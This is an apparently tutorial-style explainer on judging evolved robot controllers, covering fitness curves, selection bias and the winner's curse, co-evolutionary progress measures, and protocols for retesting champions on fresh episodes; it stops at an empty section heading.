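# Judging evolved agents: fitness curves, inspection of the best individual, and how much testing is enough

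## What an evolved controller is and what it means to say that it works

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed robots, or more often the programs that control them, instead of designing them by hand. A computer generates many candidates at random, scores each one on a task, keeps the better ones, and makes altered copies of them. It then repeats the scoring, selection and copying for tens or hundreds of generations. When the candidates are artificial neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it is and whether it works, and the scores are the obvious place to look first.

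A fitness curve can look right when the result is wrong. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post by a research group at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a recent case. A student working on soft robots, which are simulated bodies made of flexible material, began with a simple task and a standard genetic algorithm. The student sent the supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. It started low, climbed and levelled off, as such graphs do when the algorithm is working well. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot flew away, because the algorithm had evolved a body that exploited a bug in the physics simulator.

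The scores did rise, as the graph showed, but it was wrong to conclude from this that the robot did the task. The supervisor calls research that stops at the score "Kaggle Science", after the website that ranks entrants in data-science competitions by their scores. According to the post, the mistake is easy to catch with virtual robots because anyone can watch them, but it could also happen in optimisation problems where there is much less to see.

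### One small task, step by step

A small experiment shows the whole procedure. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, put two simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 cm across, in a walled arena one metre square. A dark disc on the floor, 10 cm in radius, represented food, and a robot could detect it only by driving over it. Each robot could also send its partner a one-bit signal.

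The controller is the part of the robot that computes motor commands from sensor readings. Here it is a neural network with 17 inputs (proximity sensors, floor sensors, the partner's signal and two internal "motivations", fear and hunger). Its outputs set the speed of the two wheels and switch the signal on or off. The genome is the list of the network's 1,768 adjustable numbers. Both robots in a team carry the same genome.

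A run starts with 48 random genomes. The program turns each one into a network, installs it in the two robots and lets them drive for six episodes of 60 seconds. The food and the robots start each episode in different random positions. Fitness is the fraction of the episode that a robot spends on the food, averaged over both robots and all six episodes. The program tests all 48 networks on the same six episodes to keep the comparison fair.

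The program then selects the ten best genomes and copies them unchanged into the next generation, which researchers call elitism. It fills the other 38 places with offspring. For each one, it draws two parents at random from the best 25, takes each number from one parent or the other (crossover), and sometimes adds a little random noise (mutation). The program tests the new generation on six new episodes, and the run stops after 150 generations. By then the computer has simulated 43,200 episodes, or thirty days of robot time, in about six hours.

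Other researchers carry out these steps differently. *The Basics*, a chapter of the neuroevolution textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025), describes selection by small tournaments and by a lottery in which fitter candidates have better odds. Some algorithms replace only part of the population at a time, and some stop when a candidate reaches a required score. The problem of judging the result is the same in each case.

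The best individual of a generation, or of a whole run, is its champion. A plot of best or average fitness against generations is a fitness curve, which is what the Tsukuba student sent. Fitness alone doesn't establish how good the champion is, because the champion was selected on only six episodes and may have been lucky in them. Montes-Gonzalez therefore took the best individual from each of the last ten generations, ran those ten on 12 unused episodes, and chose the one with the highest average as the champion of the run. He then tested that champion on another 100 new episodes. This test is a post-evaluation, which means scoring a controller again after selection, on episodes that played no part in selecting it. The controller's average score in this test is its performance, as distinct from its fitness. The champions of three runs had performances of 0.588, 0.574 and 0.600.

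### Three things that "it works" can mean

Someone who says that an evolved controller works may mean that this controller does the task, that the method reliably produces controllers that do, or that the population is still improving. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Showing that a controller works requires testing it over many episodes. In BipedalWalkerHardcore, a simulated two-legged walker crosses randomly generated terrain and earns roughly 300 points for finishing a map. The task counts as solved only if the walker averages more than 300 over 100 consecutive random maps. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* (2025), another chapter of the textbook by Risi and colleagues, explains that it is fairly easy to train a walker that gets across but hard to train one that does so consistently. Some maps are easy, and a weak walker can get lucky. When they scored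 every candidate on its average over 16 maps, the final walker passed the 100-map test. Without that averaging, the best walker scored only 220 to 230. Even a genuine video of the weaker walker crossing one map would show very little about how consistently it can cross others.

A claim about a method needs many runs. Chance affects every stage of a run, and all later generations descend from one random start, so testing one champion for a hundred episodes still samples the method only once. Doncieux and colleagues (2015) write in *Evolutionary robotics* that a result obtained once shows only that it is possible. They add that this may be enough for an engineer. If the aim is one robot that crosses rough terrain, the engineer need only validate the final robot's behaviour against the problem description, and the history of the runs is irrelevant. Comparing two algorithms, however, requires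 repeated runs and statistical tests.

Episodes and runs are easy to confuse because both can be used to calculate p-values. Montes-Gonzalez ran a second version of his experiment three times, with the network placed under a built-in system of reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. Champions from that version averaged 0.362, against 0.587 for the network alone. With each run as one data point, three against three, the difference has a p-value of 0.0001. Comparing the same champions episode by episode gives a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This smaller value applies only to these particular champions, and more episodes would lower it further without adding any runs. With a gap this wide, three runs of each version are probably enough to rank the two, but they are not enough to estimate how often a result occurs. Two of the three network-only runs evolved a useful signal, and Montes-Gonzalez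 says he cannot put a frequency on that.

Even complete agreement among a few runs can be weak evidence. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes three populations of 80 small round robots that evolved to drive round a maze without collisions. Each robot had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. It could drive either way, and fitness did not depend on direction. In all three populations, the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front. If each population's direction had been random, this would still have happened one time in eight. The result is convincing mainly because there is a reason for it. Robots that drove the other way were more likely to hit corners, and so less likely to reproduce.

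The best way to summarise a set of runs depends on what the method is for. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo recommend reporting the best result for design tasks and the average or worst result for repetitive ones. Someone who wants a single good gripper can discard nine bad runs out of ten, provided the tenth gripper passes its own tests, but someone whose system has to evolve a new controller every morning can't discard the bad runs.

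Scores show that a population is still improving only if they mean the same thing in generation 20 as in generation 120. In the e-puck experiment the six episodes change every generation, so a jump from one generation to the next may come from easier starting positions. This luck evens out over many generations, but comparing scores is much harder when the opponents are evolving too. Floreano and Keller describe predator and prey robots that evolved together, each scored against the best opponents of the previous five generations. The predators became so good at catching fast-moving prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, which they no longer needed. The prey then began waiting and backing away, and later returned to a variant of an earlier strategy, racing along the walls. The predators responded by parking against a wall and waiting for them, and no strategy was stable. Because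 a predator's score depends on the prey it meets, the fitness curve can stay flat while both populations improve, or may rise only because the opponents got worse. The remedy is to rescore champions from different generations against one fixed set of episodes or opponents.

By that standard, the Tsukuba curve was decent evidence that the population had improved at whatever the fitness function measured, but there was a problem with what the function measured.

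### Why fitness is only a proxy

A fitness function is a formula that somebody writes before knowing what the controllers will do. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) distinguish behavioural terms, which score how the robot acts, from aggregate terms, which score what it has achieved, by whatever means. "Aggregate" here does not refer to averaging over episodes. Montes-Gonzalez makes much the same distinction with the words "explicit" and "implicit".

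Suppose a designer wants a robot to move around without hitting things, and might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. The robots then evolve to turn when their front sensors fire. This may prevent collisions, as the designer believes it will, but selection acts only on the turning.

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes, according to how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand:

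| Class | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching known correct outputs for given inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways that the designer expects to help | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then harder ones as the function changes | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of behaviour and full or partial completion of the task | Moderate |
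| Environmental incremental | Success in surroundings that grow steadily harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than other evolving robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

Rewarding only the outcome, as in the last row, causes a problem at the start of the run. If robots must carry objects to a nest, an outcome-only function counts the objects in the nest at the end of the episode. Random controllers almost never deliver one, so every candidate scores zero and selection cannot favor any of them. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, and they usually get around it by giving partial credit.

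Giving partial credit for failed attempts requires assumptions about what counts as progress. *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) sets a small flapping-wing aircraft the task of flying through a window. Success scores F = 1, and a failed attempt scores F = 1 / (1 + 3d), where d is the distance between the aircraft and the centre of the window when the simulation ends. A failed attempt therefore scores 0.25 at d = 1 and about 0.77 at d = 0.1. This lets evolution favour attempts that end closer to the window, but it also gives a fairly high score for ending up beside it. The formula assumes that a shorter straight-line distance to the goal means more progress, which could be false in a building full of corridors, where the straight line may lead into a dead end. The designers of the task also looked at qualities that matter to the aircraft's user but left them out of the formula,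 so an aircraft can get a perfect score while flying in a way the user would dislike.

Leaving the behaviour of interest out of the score is sometimes an advantage. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, fitness depended only on wheel speed and distance from the walls. The robots had a simulated battery that ran down in a third of the episode and recharged at a black patch in one corner. After 200 generations, the best robots toured the arena and returned to the patch with about 10% of their charge left. Because homing was not rewarded directly, the researchers could learn something about evolution from its appearance. Montes-Gonzalez rewarded only time on the food for the same reason. If he had also rewarded signalling, he could hardly have distinguished a signal that evolved from one that he had imposed.

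That freedom also means that an outcome-only function accepts any route to the outcome, including routes that exploit a fault in the simulator. Behavioural terms rule out some of those routes but, as with the robots that learned to turn, create a different gap between score and purpose. Changing the function therefore changes the problem without removing it. There is also a case for using one measure to steer the search and another to recognise success, since a score that guides evolution poorly can still be a sound test of the result. Doncieux and colleagues point to experiments by Lehman and Stanley in which selecting for novel behaviour, with the performance measure used only to recognise a good solution, led to better solutions than selecting for performance.

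A careful researcher first reads the fitness curve, then chooses the best individual by its performance on fresh episodes and watches what it does. The researcher next runs experiments to find out what the behaviour depends on, and tests the controller under conditions that did not occur during evolution. The number of episodes, viewings and runs needed depends on whether the claim is about a controller, a method or a population.

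## Reading a fitness curve

The word "fitness" on the vertical axis of a plot can refer to several different quantities. Take a toy population of four controllers, scored from 0 to 1 in each of four generations:

| Generation | The four scores | Best of generation | Best so far | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
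| 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

The best-so-far line records the highest score in any generation up to that point, so it can never fall. It would climb even if nothing were evolving. Suppose that 48 controllers, the number in the e-puck experiment, each have a 50% chance of succeeding in any episode and never change. If each controller is tested on its own six episodes in every generation, it has a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding in all six. The chance that at least one of the 48 does so is 53% in a single generation and 98% within five. Once one does, the line stays at a perfect 1 for the rest of the run, although every controller still fails half the time on average. This overestimate is called selection bias, and it comes from treating the highest of many noisy scores as an accurate measure of performance.

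The best-of-generation line shows only the best score in each generation, so it can fall. If the episodes change every generation, it can fall even when the algorithm copies its best candidates unchanged. For example, a controller might score 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. On six new episodes per generation, it would average 1 about once in 21 generations, and a third or less in nearly one generation out of five, with no change in its ability. When all the candidates face the same six episodes, as they did in the e-puck experiment, an easy set also raises the population mean. Rescoring each generation's best candidate on one fixed set of episodes removes the variation caused by changing episodes.

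The population mean includes all the offspring that mutation has damaged, so it usually lies well below the best score. Even an engineer who will keep only one controller can use the mean to help interpret the best score. If the best score jumps but the mean doesn't rise over the next few generations, the jump may have been luck, since a real improvement should spread as the candidate reproduces. If the two lines meet, the candidates may have become near copies of one another, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

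Many plots add a shaded band to show the spread between candidates, episodes or runs, and a reader can't interpret the band without knowing which. The reader also needs to know whether it shows the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their mean and shrinks as researchers add runs. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a standard-error band can be thin even when the runs ended far apart.

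### Averages that hide failure

A controller that scores 1 in six episodes out of ten and 0 in the others has the same mean, 0.6, as one that scores 0.6 every time. If the score is the fraction of a floor that a cleaning robot covers, the steady controller leaves 40% of the floor dirty every day, while the other cleans the whole floor on six days out of ten and does nothing on the other four. Which is worse depends on the job. The steady controller never finishes, but its owner knows what to expect. The standard deviation over episodes is 0 for the steady controller and 0.49 for the other, so reporting it alongside the mean is enough to distinguish them.

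Averaging over runs can hide failure too. If five of ten runs end at 0.9 and the other five at 0.1, the mean curve ends at 0.5, which no run came near. The median doesn't help much. With ten runs it is also 0.5, and with eleven, whether it is 0.9 or 0.1 depends on a single run. When only a few of many runs fail, the median is steadier than the mean but hides the failures completely.

The shape of an averaged curve can also be an artefact of averaging. Suppose each of ten runs jumps from 0 to 1 in one generation, the first at generation 10, the next at generation 20 and so on. The mean then climbs in even steps to generation 100, and someone who saw only the mean might wrongly conclude that the method improves controllers gradually.

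The simplest protection is to plot every run. Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*. For each kind of controller, they show the best score per generation in each of three runs as a dashed line, and the mean of the three in black. Their simulated robots carried objects from a source, over a slope and a storage area, to a nest. "Generalists" made the whole trip. "Droppers" took objects as far as the slope, where the objects slid down into storage, and "collectors" carried them from there to the nest.

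The specialists improved faster than the generalists. Droppers and collectors reached mean scores of 4 and 4.7 objects within 30 generations, while the generalists needed about 30 generations to score above zero consistently and ended at 5. But when Leopardi and colleagues tested the controllers in pairs, two generalists did better than a dropper with a collector. The heights of the three curves were not comparable, because a dropper started beside the objects and had one minute to score, while a generalist had four minutes to cross the arena. The specialists had also evolved alone, so their curves did not measure how well they would work together.

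Two of the collectors had equal scores, but when paired with the best dropper, one gave the best result of any specialist team and the other gave the worst. The better one covered the storage area fairly evenly, while the other circled at one side of it and probably missed objects elsewhere.

### When the opponents evolve too

When populations compete, the scoring can keep a curve flat. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada scored both predator and prey by how long the predator took to touch the prey, up to a limit of 500 control steps. A prey that survives for 400 steps scores 0.8 for that episode, and the predator scores 0.2. Because the two scores always add up to 1, two populations scored against each other can't both have rising averages, however much both improve. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through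 the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

A rising curve can be just as misleading. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players. Suppose a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5, and population B plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. A player in population A that chooses at random averages 0.5. If A's players switch to scissors every time, their average rises to 0.7, but they would now lose every bout to an opponent that always played rock. Population B then shifts towards rock, and A shifts to paper. In Cartlidge and Bullock's simplest version, the populations were back where they started after about 40 generations. Both had kept adapting to their current opponents without getting better at the game.

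When such relative scores lie between 0 and 1, the curve alone can't distinguish progress from cycling or aimless drift. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of these scores "effectively meaningless", which goes slightly too far, because a curve stuck at 0 or 1 shows that one side wins every match. All its opponents then score the same, so selection can't favor any of them.

Rescoring champions against opponents from other generations avoids this problem. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Cliff and Miller proposed a way to display the results. Each champion plays the current opposing champion and all the earlier ones, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradation, with the biggest wins against the oldest opponents, while regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands.

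Among 22 published grids, Cartlidge and Bullock counted eight that showed progress, four that showed no progress and ten with an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. They showed that random drift can also produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. They advise adding an analysis specific to the problem, such as a record of when each population favoured each move.

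Cliff and Miller's grid tests individuals only against opponents from earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano's "master tournament" adds opponents from later generations, which fills in the other half of the grid. If the rows are predators and the columns are prey, each row shows how one predator does against older and newer prey. Each column shows how successive predators do against the same prey, so the scores within a column are directly comparable.

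Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, used this method on simulated predator and prey robots that evolved for 150,000 generations. The two populations' scores against each other stayed roughly stable, with the predators' drifting downwards, even though both populations improved a great deal. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

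Those populations evolved under an algorithm that periodically tested robots against opponents they had not been training against, and discarded those that had improved only against their training opponents. Simione and Nolfi also ran a version without this filter. Its robots still had to do at least as well as their parents against current opponents to survive, but they showed no progress in tests against older opponents or those of the final generation.

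The opponents in a master tournament all come from one run, so they may share the same weaknesses. A stricter test uses opponents from independent runs. Nolfi and Pagliuca used both tests in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) to compare four algorithms, with ten runs of each. Three draw opponents from an archive of past champions, and the fourth, called Generalist, is a version of Simione and Nolfi's filter. Averaged over runs, all four made progress in the long term, but only Generalist improved in every phase of evolution, while the others sometimes got worse. Nolfi and Pagliuca then played all 40 champion predators against all 40 champion prey. Generalist predators averaged 0.57, compared with 0.28 to 0.42 for the rest, and Generalist prey averaged 0.72, compared with 0.51 to 0.61. These results come from a single task, and Nolfi helped invent the winning method, but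 the experiment's design is a good model for comparing competitive algorithms.

A less demanding way to measure progress is to test against one opponent that never changes. Nelson (2003), in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved robot teams to play capture the flag and tested the best controllers from successive generations against a hand-written program, in tournaments of 240 games. These scores can be compared across generations, but they measure skill only against that program and stop showing improvement once the evolved team wins every game.

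### A rising curve and the bodies it leaves out

Even with no opponents, a fitness curve covers only the candidates the algorithm tried and their scores at the time. This matters when researchers evolve a robot's body together with its controller. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, chose a problem small enough to map completely. Their simulated soft robots had up to nine blocks on a three-by-three grid, each soft, rigid or able to stretch in one direction, which allows 1,305,840 usable bodies. They evolved a controller for each body for 300 generations and used the best score at travelling across flat ground as an estimate of what the body could do.

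Mertan and Cheney then let three standard algorithms evolve bodies and controllers together, in 100 runs each of 10,000 generations. Age-fitness Pareto optimisation protects newer lineages from competition with older ones that have had longer to improve. MAP-Elites keeps the best robot for each combination of active and passive blocks. Morphological innovation protection eases the selection pressure on robots whose bodies have just changed. Mertan and Cheney counted a champion as near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the range between the worst and best robots' scores.

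| Algorithm | Near-optimal champions, out of 100 | Champions with a better body one block away, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 | 38 |
| Morphological innovation protection | 13 | 57 |

The right-hand column is surprising because a single mutation could have reached those better bodies. But a robot with a mutated body inherits a controller adapted to its parent's body, so it moves badly at first, and selection discards it before its controller can adapt. Mertan and Cheney compared the actual selections with those the algorithms would have made based on each body's potential, and found that all three algorithms regularly rejected the more promising body. When they evolved bodies alone, using the estimated potential as the score, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies with a smaller population and a tenth of the generations.

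The estimates are rough, especially for the best bodies, whose ranking was still changing after 300 generations. Mertan and Cheney raised the estimates for 94,201 bodies after joint evolution found better controllers for them. This error probably makes the right-hand column too low, since the champions' bodies had received far more controller training than most of their neighbours. How far the result extends to larger robots and harder tasks is still unknown. Joint evolution also had an advantage for two of the five best bodies, since evolving a controller for the finished body alone was unlikely to match its result.

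Mertan and Cheney trace individual lineages and don't plot a population's fitness curve, but such a curve could mislead. The best score rises whenever a controller gets better at driving the body it already has, so the curve can climb for thousands of generations while the algorithm discards better bodies. A plateau looks the same whether the search has found the best body or is one block away from a better one. A researcher who suspects this can take a sample of rejected bodies, train their controllers for longer and score them again.

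### Warning signs

A sudden jump in a fitness curve is a reason to investigate before going further, though it has several innocent explanations. The bootstrap problem can hold the score at zero until some candidate first succeeds, much as it did for the generalists in the foraging experiment. Changes in the test conditions also cause jumps. In Simione and Nolfi's curves, jumps occur every 100 generations, when the algorithm selects new robots and new opponents. If the conditions did not change, the candidate behind the jump may have found a real solution or an exploit, meaning a way to score through a flaw in the fitness function or the simulator. Smoothing the curve with a moving average over 100 generations shows the trend well, but it makes jumps harder to spot because it turns a one-generation jump into a gentle slope.

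A score above the physical maximum means that either the simulator or the scoring is wrong. Researchers can work out this maximum before the run starts. For example, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 10 cm per second can travel at most 6 metres in a 60-second episode, so a recorded distance of 9 metres is physically impossible. A score below the maximum can still come from an exploit.

Near-zero variance is easier to overlook because it looks like reliability. If a controller gets exactly the same score from ten supposedly random starting positions, the program may be reusing one random seed, or the score may not depend on what the controller does. Identical scores across a population can mean that all the candidates have become copies of one another, or that they are all failing in the same way. If supposedly separate runs produce identical curves, the runs almost certainly weren't independent.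 Near-zero variance is harmless if the task is easy and every controller has reached the maximum score, which is simple to check.

### What averages are good for

Averages can show things that no single example can, such as stagnation. A video of the champion from generation 150 doesn't show whether the champion from generation 60 was just as good. Simione and Nolfi's final predators chased skilfully, anticipating their prey and reversing direction to block its escape. But in tests against prey from the last generation, predators showed no detectable improvement after about generation 80,000, though five runs could have been too few to reveal a small one.

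Averages also let researchers compare methods. Nolfi and Pagliuca's final test had 1,600 pairings of predator and prey, too many for anyone to watch and judge fairly. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a handful of pairings could have made almost any of the four algorithms look best.

Averages are important mainly because they limit the choice of a flattering example. In Mertan and Cheney's experiment, morphological innovation protection produced the best robot of all 300 runs, but its champions were slightly worse overall than those of the other two algorithms. A paper that showed only each algorithm's best robot would have ranked it first. An unflattering example can be just as misleading. One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's Generalist predators is effective against most prey, but it would look useless to anyone who saw it chase only one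 particular champion prey, whose back-and-forth movement leaves the predator spinning harmlessly on the spot.

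## Choosing a champion when scores are noisy

After reading the fitness curve, the researcher has to pick one controller. The one with the highest score is often not the best in the population, and its score is usually too high. In the earlier example of 48 equally able controllers, the winner's lead was entirely luck. Real candidates differ in ability, so part of the lead is genuine, and the researcher can estimate roughly how much with a short calculation.

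### How much of the lead is luck

A candidate's score is its true performance plus an error that depends on the episodes it happened to get. Across the population the errors roughly cancel. They don't cancel for the winner, because a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to come first. If the errors and the true performances both follow bell curves, then on average:

true lead = observed lead × true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

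Both leads are distances above the population mean. The true variance measures how much the candidates truly differ, and the noise variance measures the size of the errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this rule for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They note that it is a form of the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will reach the next generation.

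Suppose that 48 candidates get six episodes each, that their true performances have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each candidate's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging six episodes reduces the noise to 0.25/√6, or about 0.10. The true variance is 0.0025 and the noise variance 0.0104, so on average only 19% of a candidate's lead over the mean is real. The observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.114 (the square root of 0.0129), and the highest of 48 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.23 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore leads by about 0.25, of which about 0.05 is real. If the population mean is 0.50, the winner scores about 0.75 and then averages about 0.55 on new episodes.

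The winner is also unlikely to be the best of the 48, whose true lead would be about 0.11. More episodes per candidate make the score more honest and the choice better:

| Episodes per candidate | Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's observed lead | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With a larger population, the winner would be a slightly better controller, but its score would be more exaggerated. With 1,000 candidates and six episodes each, the winner would lead by about 0.37, of which 0.07 would reflect a real difference in performance.

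Ordinary error bars don't solve the problem. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that picking the best performer biases its observed performance upwards, which invalidates standard measures of uncertainty. In the six-episode example, a conventional 95% interval extends 0.20 either side of the winner's score. That score is about 0.20 too high on average, so the interval misses the true performance about half the time instead of one time in twenty.

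A researcher can't observe the true variance but can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the 48 averages. The noise variance comes from how much each candidate's scores vary between episodes. If all the candidates face the same six episodes, only the noise that differs between candidates matters, for example when one happens to suit those starting positions.

With these estimates, the researcher can correct every score by pulling it towards the population mean, a method called shrinkage. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts for language models, applies it to candidates measured with different precision. The noisier a candidate's score, the more of its lead over the mean it loses, which can change the ranking. For example, with a population mean of 0.50 and the variances above, a controller that averages 0.75 over six episodes shrinks to 0.55, but one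 that averages 0.65 over 100 episodes shrinks only to 0.62, so the second is the better choice.

But the bell-curve assumption can fail. When Hu and Tang compared the formula with scores on several hundred extra test items, its estimate of the real fraction was off by 0.064 on average, and it was too high where a few candidates were disastrously bad. Offspring damaged by mutation have the same effect in an evolved population. They increase the true variance but have little bearing on differences near the top, so the formula overestimates how much of the winner's lead is real. The correction is useful when no more episodes are available, but otherwise it is better to test the controller again.

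### Three separate sets of episodes

The usual remedy has three stages. The algorithm first scores every candidate on a few episodes and breeds from the better ones. The researcher then tests a handful of finalists on new episodes and picks the champion. Finally, the researcher tests the champion on another set of new episodes and reports its average score on those.

The second stage retests only the candidates with the highest scores. In the example, suppose that the top ten of the 48 candidates each get 30 new episodes, and the one with the best new average becomes the champion. Its true lead over the population mean is then about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the original winner. Spreading the same 300 extra episodes evenly over all 48 candidates would have given a true lead of only about 0.06.

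The third stage is necessary because the second also selects the highest of ten noisy scores. Even though the second stage uses new episodes, the champion's average over its 30 episodes suggests a lead of about 0.13, which is still 0.05 too high.

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) followed this pattern on a large scale, evolving networks with more than four million parameters to play Atari video games. Each of about 1,000 candidates played one episode per generation. The top ten then played 30 more, and the one with the highest mean became that generation's elite. This added about 30% to the number of episodes, which they counted as part of the training budget. At the end of a run, they took the highest-scoring elite from any generation and averaged its score over 200 independent evaluations. The score that got it selected was probably inflated, because it was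 the highest of hundreds, but the reported average was not. The e-puck study used the same three stages on a smaller scale, with 6, 12 and 100 episodes.

In *Limited Evaluation Evolutionary Optimization of Large Neural Networks*, Prellberg and Kramer (2018) evolved networks to recognise handwritten digits, using the split into training, validation and test data familiar from machine learning. They used 45,000 images for evolution and 5,000 for comparing settings, and reserved another 10,000 for the final experiment.

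The reporting episodes give an unbiased score only if they play no part in choosing the champion. Suppose a researcher tests a champion on 100 episodes, finds the result disappointing, and tests other controllers the same way until 20 have been tried. If all 20 are equally good and the standard deviation across episodes is 0.25, the highest of the 20 mean scores will be about 0.05 too high. The third stage has become another selection stage, like the second, so the winner needs to be tested again on new episodes.

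This bias is small when the controllers differ greatly and the tests are long. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) evolved teams of four simulated robots to carry objects down a slope to a nest. They scored each candidate three times per generation during evolution, then tested the final controllers of their 22 runs 30 times each. The best controller collected 135 objects on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the standard error of its mean was 2.6. The eight best controllers averaged from about 100 to 135 objects, and several others did much worse. These differences are large enough that luck can account for only a few of the objects in the winner's average.

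New episodes also have to differ in the ways that matter for the task. In pole balancing, long a standard test in neuroevolution, the controller pushes a cart along a track to keep one or two hinged poles upright. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) report in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* that most earlier studies of the two-pole version scored each controller in a single episode that always started the same way. The cart stood in the middle of the track, the longer pole leaned by about four degrees, and nothing was moving. Luck plays no part in such a score, so repeating the episode would add no information. The controller does encounter other states as the cart and poles move, but only some of those that could occur. Testing the champion from many other starting states shows how it copes with the rest.

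Pagliuca and Nolfi gave each candidate controller 20 random starting states and tested the best controllers on 500 others. The score was the fraction of the time limit that a controller kept the cart and poles within bounds. With a simple evolutionary strategy, controllers that had faced the same 20 starts throughout the run averaged 0.043 on the new ones. When the 20 starts changed every ten generations, the average was 0.335. This change helped four of the five algorithms they tried, though by very different amounts. Changing the starts every generation was worse than changing them less often for two of the algorithms, including the simple strategy, which then averaged 0.151.

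They also varied the number of starts per candidate while keeping the total number of episodes fixed. For xNES, an algorithm that evolves a probability distribution over networks instead of a fixed set of them, performance was 0.087 with one start, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. More starts per candidate make selection more accurate but leave fewer generations in which to improve. The scores that guide evolution can therefore be fairly noisy, provided the researcher doesn't use them to choose or describe the champion.

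### Which candidates to test again

Testing every candidate from every generation at length would take far too many episodes, so the researcher needs a shortlist. One option is to test only the last generation. In a run the size of the e-puck experiment, giving each of the 48 final candidates 100 new episodes takes 4,800 episodes, compared with the 43,200 used for evolution. This works well if the last generation contains the run's best controller, but that controller may have scored badly by chance in an earlier generation and been dropped, especially if the algorithm doesn't copy its best candidates forward.

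Another option is to test the top scorer of each generation. With 150 generations and 100 episodes per test, that takes 15,000 episodes. Pagliuca and Nolfi prefer this method, and they have evidence that it finds controllers that the method using fewer episodes would miss. They divided each pole-balancing run into ten equal phases and recorded when its best controller appeared. For four of the five algorithms, the best controller usually appeared near the end, but in a fair number of runs it appeared in the middle, and in some near the beginning.

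Their protocol has two weaknesses. First, it puts forward only one candidate per generation, the one most likely to have been lucky. In the worked example, the top scorer's true lead is less than half that of the best candidate, so testing several high scorers from each of a few generations may be a better use of the same episodes. Second, they apparently used the same 500 starts both to choose the best controller of the run and to measure its performance. The resulting bias is probably modest with 500 episodes, but it could be larger in their car-racing and swarm experiments, where they used only 25 and 20.

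*Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning* (Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that maintains a champion throughout the run instead of choosing one at the end. It rescores the champion in every iteration and records the mean of all its scores. A new candidate becomes a challenger if its single score beats that mean. The algorithm then scores the challenger at least as many times as it has scored the champion, and replaces the champion only if the challenger's mean is higher. If there are several challengers, it tests them in order of score.

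This method suits physical robots, where every episode takes real time. Most candidates get only one episode, and the researcher can stop at any moment with a champion that has already survived many tests. But challenges take more episodes as the run goes on, because a challenger needs as many scores as the champion, which may have 80. A good candidate also never gets to challenge if its only score was low through bad luck.

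A weaker challenger can still win. If its true performance is worse by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, it will look better about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that when such a candidate wins, its measured advantage is too high by about one and a half standard deviations. In Stork and colleagues' method, later scores gradually reduce this error in the champion's mean. But the mean still includes scores that helped the champion win, so the published figure should come from a separate final test.

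### Should the algorithm rescore parents during the search?

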